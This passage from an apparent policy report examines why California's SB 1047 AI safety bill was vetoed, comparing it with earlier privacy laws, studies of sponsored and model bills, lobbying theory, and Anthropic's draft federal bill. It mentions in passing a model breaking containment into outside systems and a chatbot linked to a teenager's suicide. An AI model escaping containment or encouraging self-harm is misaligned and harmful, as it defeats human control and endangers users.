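Brown had vetoed three of Leno's earlier bills: a 2011 bill on searching the phones of people under arrest, a 2012 bill on location data and a 2013 bill on email. He objected to the email bill partly because its rules on notifying suspects could interfere with investigations. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. SB 178 covered more kinds of data than any of the bills Brown had vetoed, and he signed it in October 2015.

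SB 178 also needed more votes than usual, because California's constitution requires two-thirds of each house to approve a law that excludes relevant evidence from criminal trials. That meant 54 votes in the Assembly, where SB 1047 received 48. A Republican senator, Joel Anderson, was joint author of SB 178, which helped it win support from both parties.

The law is still in force. The legislature amended it in 2016 in response to law enforcement concerns, partly by easing the rules for devices that record which numbers a phone calls, but kept the warrant requirement.

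### How SB 1047 compares

| | Consumer Privacy Act, 2018 | Design Code, 2022 | Electronic Communications Privacy Act, 2015 | SB 1047, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | Mactaggart, Ross and Arney's initiative | A British regulator's code, adapted for California | Civil liberties lawyers and Leno's office, after his earlier bills | Wiener's outline, developed with three sponsors |
| Sponsors' expertise | Little in technology | Children's rights and the British code | Privacy law and litigation | AI research and testing, plus youth and economic advocacy |
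| Money | Over $3 million for signatures | A media campaign of unknown cost | Permanent legal staff | CAIS Action Fund spent about $2.4 million in 2024, not all on the bill |
| Leverage | An initiative about to go on the ballot | Instagram's research; rules already in force in Britain | Technology companies' support; a Supreme Court ruling | Scientists' endorsements and favorable polls |
| What opponents got | Far fewer lawsuits; easier amendment | Possibly a later start and time to fix violations | Easier rules for some phone records | No new regulator; fines mostly only after harm |
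| Governor | Brown signed | Newsom signed | Brown signed after vetoing three related bills | Newsom vetoed |
| Survival | In force and expanded | Partly blocked; replacement starts in 2027 | In force with amendments | Never became law; parts revived in SB 53 |

SB 1047's sponsors knew their subject at least as well as Mactaggart knew his. They also accepted major amendments, so a refusal to compromise doesn't explain why they failed. The Design Code is the closest comparison. In both cases, the bill had outside sponsors, trade groups opposed it, there was no ballot initiative behind it, and Newsom was governor.

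### Whether a ballot threat would have saved it

A governor cannot veto an initiative. If the sponsors of SB 1047 had qualified one for the November 2024 ballot, Newsom would have had to weigh the bill against an initiative that neither he nor the industry could amend. Companies might have preferred the bill, as many preferred a privacy bill to a privacy initiative in 2018.

The threat would have been expensive. By 2024 an initiative needed 546,651 valid signatures because the requirement depends on turnout in the last election for governor. At Mactaggart's 2018 cost, scaled up for the higher requirement, gathering them would have taken about

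$3 million × (546,651 ÷ 365,880) ≈ $4.5 million

That is more than the CAIS Action Fund raised in 2024, and it leaves out the rise in signature prices and the cost of the election campaign. A group could not have paid for it from its ordinary budget, though a large donor could have.

The Design Code, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and SB 53 all became law without a ballot initiative, so the lack of one can't be the main reason for SB 1047's veto. But Mactaggart's initiative explains why legislators who had let AB 375 die passed a new version unanimously within a week.

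### Harms that had not happened

People could point to data sales, Instagram's effect on teenagers and police searches of phones, but SB 1047 dealt with disasters that no AI model was known to have caused. Newsom complained about a lack of evidence in his veto message. He changed his position on shutdown rules after the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that visible harm influenced him.

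But he also signed SB 53, which is about catastrophic risks, almost ten months before that attack. And visible harm did not always persuade him. In October 2025, months after a California teenager died by suicide following conversations with ChatGPT, he vetoed a bill to keep chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure the bots wouldn't encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that he had signed a milder chatbot law hours earlier.

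In September 2026 Newsom signed a chatbot safety law named after the teenager, Adam Raine. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) that OpenAI, whose product was involved, publicly supported the law. The evidence of harm was already strong when he vetoed the earlier bill, so his decisions seem to have also depended on what a bill required and whether companies would accept it.

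### The research body and the governor

There is less evidence that SB 1047 failed because one of its sponsors came out of a research center. Newsom mentioned neither CAIS's funding nor Dan Hendrycks's shares in Gray Swan in his veto message, and the other two sponsors did no AI research. SB 53 passed without CAIS as a sponsor, but it also lacked SB 1047's liability provisions and had Anthropic's endorsement, so CAIS's absence may have made no difference.

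Governor Newsom's position explains more, because he alone stopped a bill that both houses had passed. He was willing to sign laws written by advocates, even over the technology industry's objections, as he did with the Design Code. The Los Angeles Times describes him as trying to balance safety with innovation and as rejecting online safety bills he considered too restrictive or premature. When he signed SB 53, he said California could protect communities while "ensuring that the growing AI industry continues to thrive", according to CBS News.

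Brown's record suggests that a veto need not mean permanent opposition, since he signed a broader privacy bill two years after rejecting a narrower one. By then the Supreme Court had ruled on phone searches, and the largest technology companies supported the bill. Newsom signed SB 53 after his own experts had reported and Wiener had removed the provisions the industry disliked most. Newsom therefore most likely vetoed SB 1047 because its terms still burdened a powerful industry more than he would accept, at a time when he could treat the danger as hypothetical.

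### The limits of the comparison

Four cases can't test that explanation properly. If each of the four possible causes is either present or absent, there are

2^4 = 16

possible combinations, and four cases cover at most four of them. Only one of these bills met a veto, so anything unique to SB 1047 could seem to be the reason. The computing threshold, Nancy Pelosi's opposition and the size of the AI industry in 2024 would all fit as well.

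The three earlier laws are also well known partly because they passed. Many sponsored bills die in committee without attracting much attention, and some of those probably had expert authors, generous donors or a sympathetic governor. Because the comparison leaves out failed bills, it can't show whether any of these advantages makes a bill more likely to pass. It also includes no law that legislators wrote without a sponsor, so it can't show whether advocates write better laws than legislators do.

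Even the number of successes depends on when they are counted. The Design Code would have looked like a failure in October 2023, because a judge had just blocked all of it, but by April 2026 companies had to follow much of it.

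## Arguments and evidence about research groups writing legislation

Political scientists and reporters have counted thousands of lesser-known bills written by outsiders, which are better evidence of what usually happens than a few famous laws. Between 1993 and 2014, outside groups sponsored 40% of the bills that California legislators introduced and more than 60% of those that became law.

### How often outside groups sponsor bills

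Those figures come from the political scientist Mary Kroeger (2022), in *Groups as Lawmakers*. She took the sponsors' names from the analyses that legislative staff write. If P is the share of all bills that became law, her figures imply these rates of passage:

sponsored bills: 0.60P ÷ 0.40 = 1.5P

other bills: 0.40P ÷ 0.60 ≈ 0.67P

A sponsored bill was therefore at least 2.25 times as likely to become law as an unsponsored one.

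Sponsored bills may pass more often because groups can pick bills and authors with good prospects. Kroeger compared sponsored bills with similar unsponsored ones and still found that sponsorship was significantly related to passage. But matching bills this way corrects only for what a researcher can measure, and a lobbyist's private sense of a bill's chances is hard to measure.

The San Jose Mercury News had found much the same in 2010, after a team led by Karen de Sá investigated for more than a year. California Healthline's *Lobbyists Sponsor Almost 40% of Bills in Calif. Legislature* reports the newspaper's finding that outside groups sponsored more than 1,800 bills in 2007–08, about 39% of the total. Roughly half of these became law, compared with about 20% of other bills. In the next session, outside groups sponsored 37% of bills, according to Consumer Watchdog.

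Other counts are lower. Lake Tahoe News' *Interest groups often write legislation* describes a newspaper analysis of about 4,800 bills from 2011–12, which found a sponsor listed for 27%. All these figures are minimums, because legislators don't have to name a sponsor and often refuse to, according to staff and lobbyists who spoke to KQED. KQED's *Bills Sponsored in Sacramento by Outside Groups Usually Become Law* reports that 116 of the 120 legislators carried at least one sponsored bill in 2013–14.

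The counts cover unions, cities, state agencies and trade associations as well as public interest groups, so they don't show how bills from research groups fare.

### Copied bills

In 2019 USA TODAY, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity published "Copy, Paste, Legislate", an investigation of model bills, which are ready-made texts that groups offer to legislators in many states. The newspapers' software compared known model bills with nearly a million bills from Congress and all 50 states. It found at least 10,000 near-complete copies over eight years. More than 2,100 of them became law.

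The reporters found copied text in about 1% of the bills, far below California's 40%, because they were counting something narrower. Their software missed bills that borrowed an idea but reworded it, and it couldn't have detected a bill like SB 1047, which the sponsors helped write for one legislator. Of the copied bills, 21% became law, but without the rate for other bills, that doesn't show whether copying helped.

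Of more than 50 legislators interviewed about copied bills they had put their names to, half knew the bills were copied, but 20 either didn't know the source or claimed to have written at least part of the text. Thomas Murt, a Pennsylvania representative, was stunned to learn that he had signed on to 72 copied bills. Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, who studies these networks, found that inexperienced legislators copied more. Kroeger found a similar pattern with sponsored bills in California.

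### Help for allies, or capture by experts

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) argues that most lobbyists give friendly legislators free research, political intelligence and labor so that they can do more of what they already wanted to do, rather than trying to change minds or buy votes. The argument is meant to explain why lobbyists spend most of their effort on legislators who already agree with them.

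The theory assumes that influencing policy takes work and that legislators have too little time and staff to do it. It also assumes that legislators care about several issues, some more than others, while lobbyists specialize.

Suppose a senator's office has 100 hours a week and spends 30 of them on AI. A lobbyist gives it 20 hours of finished work, such as a speech the senator already planned to give. If the office keeps dividing its time in the same proportions, AI gets

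30% × 120 = 36 hours

which is only 6 more than before, and the other issues get the remaining 14. An office that spent 60% of its time on AI would have gained 12 hours for it, so a lobbyist does best by helping the keenest ally.

Hall and Deardorff thought lobbying usually resembles a matching grant, because the legislator's staff have to contribute too. If a group adds one hour for every hour the office spends on AI, the office's original 30 hours produce 60 hours of work. Each staff hour spent on AI now produces twice as much work, so the office might raise its own share to 40 hours and get 80, while cutting its time on other issues from 70 hours to 60.

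In the rival account, capture, a legislator who can't check a technical draft has to trust whoever supplied it, so the supplier ends up deciding what the law requires. Older theories of capture mostly involved trading campaign money for votes. Hall and Deardorff pointed out that these theories can't easily explain why legislators give so much access to research groups with no money or votes to offer. Either capture through expertise or the subsidy account could explain that access.

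Lawrence Lessig, who later endorsed SB 1047, argued that subsidies can corrupt politics even when nobody changes their mind. According to Matt Yglesias's summary, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011), legislators gradually spend more time on the parts of their agendas that "moneyed interests also support", because some causes have well-funded lobbyists to help and others don't.

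### Which account fits SB 1047

The subsidy account predicts that the sponsors would help a legislator who already agreed with them. Calvin's usual version of events fits this prediction, because in it Wiener had already published his outline when he recruited the sponsors. The Action Fund was small and had little to offer a politician except technical help.

But the theory takes the legislator's opinions as given. If CAIS staff helped convince Wiener of the risks, they were changing a legislator's mind, which Hall and Deardorff considered relatively uncommon.

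The theory also predicts that lobbyists will seldom lobby the undecided, but the sponsors of SB 1047 spent much of 2024 trying to win over undecided people, above all Newsom. Free labor helps a senator write a bill, but a governor needs no help to veto one, so the theory explains how the bill got written better than it explains why it failed.

The positive safety determination, CAIS's most distinctive idea, was gone from the bill by June, and Wiener had already removed the wording that could have given CAIS's recommendations legal force. These changes suggest that CAIS had not captured the process. If it had, its ideas should have survived, because nobody else could have judged them.

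There is better evidence that lawmakers depended on other experts. Anthropic drew on its experience of writing a safety policy to argue for 15 requests and got all or part of 11, though the prospect of its political support may also have helped. Members of Congress reportedly relied on Fei-Fei Li's outdated claim about a kill switch.

This evidence mostly concerns amendments. CAIS could have had more control over the first draft, when fewer people were checking its work.

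### The case for research groups as drafters

Legislators routinely carry bills on subjects they don't know well. Speaking about the complex language in one of his own bills, Assemblymember Ken Cooley told KQED, "I am certainly not an energy expert." Whoever drafted SB 1047 had to define a computing threshold and specify when a modified model became a new one. Wiener wanted the full text about four months after his outline, and a research group already had people who could start work.

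The legislature could hire its own specialists instead. Proposition 140, a 1990 ballot measure, imposed term limits and cut the legislature's budget. In a 2024 paper, Kroeger and two colleagues used the measure to argue that a legislature with greater capacity is less open to interest groups' influence. Hiring specialists would be better in the long term than relying on sponsors, but AI companies pay them far more than a legislature can, and new hires would have come too late for a bill due in four months.

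Supporters can also argue that a research charity has public goals, unlike a trade association whose members stand to profit. This is fair to say of CAIS, except for Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan. But drafters of all kinds claim to serve the public, so a stated mission is weak evidence about a bill, and readers still have to examine the clauses. For example, the Asbestos Transparency Act made it harder for people with an asbestos-related cancer to sue. It was a model bill from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an industry-supported group that writes bills for state legislators.

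### The case against

The democratic objection is that voters can't remove a sponsor. *How lobbyists have taken over the legislative process* (de Sá, 2010) describes a lobbyist writing a bill to help a client and then looking for a lawmaker to introduce it. ALEC's Bill Meierling replied that legislators who don't represent their constituents will answer for it in elections. His reply is weak when legislators don't know what they have signed, as Murt didn't, but it is stronger for SB 1047 because Wiener knew the bill in detail.

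Donor influence is a harder problem. Nobody has shown that Open Philanthropy asked for a clause in SB 1047, but Lessig's argument applies even if it didn't. By paying for experts on catastrophic risk, a donor makes bills about catastrophes easier to write than bills about other issues, such as discrimination. Encode Justice and Economic Security brought other concerns to the coalition, but this reduced the problem only slightly because the bill's main duties still dealt with catastrophes. Companies opposing the bill could also pay for experts, so ending donations to research groups would have left legislators more dependent on industry.

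A research group that lobbies also risks its reputation for neutrality. Hall and Deardorff cite research by Jeffrey Berry suggesting that credibility is one of citizen groups' main advantages in lobbying. A company that fought SB 1047 might suspect that CAIS chose the questions in its AI tests to make models look dangerous. Having a separate lobbying arm does little to ease that suspicion, because the same man runs both organizations.

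Sponsoring SB 1047 appears to have done CAIS little damage so far. AI companies still reported their scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test that CAIS and Scale AI released in January 2025. But legislators may be more suspicious than engineers, who can check a test's questions. Staying out of politics also has a drawback, because people who understand the research less well may then turn it into law.

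### OpenAI's subpoena to Encode

In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena from OpenAI to Nathan Calvin's home. Calvin had left the CAIS Action Fund to become general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and was working on SB 53. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI, and Encode had filed a brief supporting his attempt to block the company's conversion to a for-profit business.

On X that October, Calvin wrote that OpenAI's subpoena demanded his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, and he accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had chosen to enter the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind Encode. Encode said Musk did not fund it.

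OpenAI had some reason to ask about money, since a brief carries less weight if one of the parties secretly paid for it. That reason doesn't justify demanding messages with legislators about a pending bill. Such a demand can discourage legislators from talking to a small group, and answering it takes up the group's lawyers' time while the bill is before the legislature.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

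On 16 October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own AI safety bill. Anthropic confirmed this the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* sets out the main terms of the company's bill. Developers of the most powerful models would have to test them, disclose the findings and submit to independent evaluators. They could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. No other federal agency could halt one. The bill would override some state laws, including California's.

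When Anthropic published the policy framework behind its draft bill in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. But in October, critics mostly complained that the bill was too lax. Zvi Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

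Calvin wrote that the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objected that it would stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. For instance, a judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, but the bill listed no considerations in favor of suspension. He thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does.

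Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" and liked its provisions on auditors' access to information. But he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July, and criticized the lack of government licensing for auditors, who might compete to offer the least bothersome audit. Alex Bores, who carried New York's RAISE Act in the state Assembly, pointed out that the bill fell short of Anthropic's own framework. The company had written in June that Congress shouldn't override state laws without a federal regime at least as strong as that framework.

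The limits on halting models would have protected Anthropic's business, and they resemble its position in 2024, when it objected to injunctions issued before any harm had occurred. Bullock suggested a more sympathetic reason for the limits, which was that a president could abuse an emergency power against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds to worry because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks that June.

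Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, replied publicly, and Mowshowitz reprinted his answer with comments. Cimino said policymakers wanted to see what the framework would look like as a bill, and that Anthropic had shared the text with a small number of offices. He noted that the harm threshold came from California law and that the bill let a judge stop a company's internal use of a model as well as its release. He promised clearer language on the states' role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating shutdown. He conceded less on halting models, saying that courts should apply "a meaningful standard" but not one so high that the power went unused.

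Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to stop a model first and argue afterward, because some AI accidents might be irreversible. He also pointed out that the July attack on Hugging Face would not have met the threshold. This is a strong objection to relying on the threshold alone, though Cimino said a separate clause required companies to report a model that broke containment and got into outside systems.

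On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed that federal law set minimum requirements, let states go further, and have government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). This responded to critics' objections on both state laws and licensing, but their criticism may not fully explain the proposal. Democrats had won both houses of Congress that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 19 November Representative Lori Trahan had announced that the FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

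### What drafters disclose, and what they could

| Drafter | Does the public learn who wrote the text? | Is the draft public? | Are the funders public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research group sponsoring a California bill | Usually learns the sponsor's name, but not which clauses it wrote | No | Totals in tax returns, but usually not donors' names |
| Company drafting a federal bill | Only if someone says so | Not unless someone releases or leaks it | Its commercial interest is usually obvious |
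| Group offering model bills | Often not from the bill itself | Sometimes | Varies |

The simplest reform would require legislators to name every sponsor. Critics of model bills have asked for something similar, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *If corporations write a bill, should lawmakers have to tell you*. The Goldsmith Awards' *Sponsored Bills in Sacramento* reports that after de Sá's series, legislative leaders proposed rule changes, and outside groups pushed for disclosure of lobbyists' meetings and sponsors' campaign contributions. Some Sacramento reporters complained that she had revealed little new, according to CJR's *More On Outside Interests Inside Sacramento* (2010), but most voters don't know the Capitol as well as those reporters do. Requiring legislators to name sponsors would have changed nothing for SB 1047, whose sponsors were public from the start.

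Publishing drafts would have helped more. A sponsor could file the text it gave the bill's author and any amendments it later proposed, and the legislature could post them before the first hearing. That would have largely settled the argument about who wrote SB 1047. Anthropic's critics found faults in the leaked text within a weekend, and the company then agreed to address them. But people negotiate less freely when every suggestion becomes public, and a sponsor determined to hide its role could still dictate changes over the phone.

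Requiring groups to name their funders would address Lessig's worry most directly, but it is legally risky. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to report their major donors to the Attorney General, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. A rule covering only large gifts to groups that sponsor bills would have a clearer purpose, but courts might still strike it down. The subpoena to Encode suggests that donors to groups that criticize powerful companies also have reason to fear exposure.

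It would be much less burdensome for witnesses to declare their financial interests. Mark Behrens testified for the asbestos bill in at least 13 states while he was a paid consultant to an arm of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Colorado senator who called him as an expert told the reporters that he hadn't known about the Chamber. He would have learned of it from a one-line declaration, and California legislators would have learned the same way about Hendrycks's shares in July 2024. Declarations by witnesses would not have covered Li, because she made her case in a magazine.
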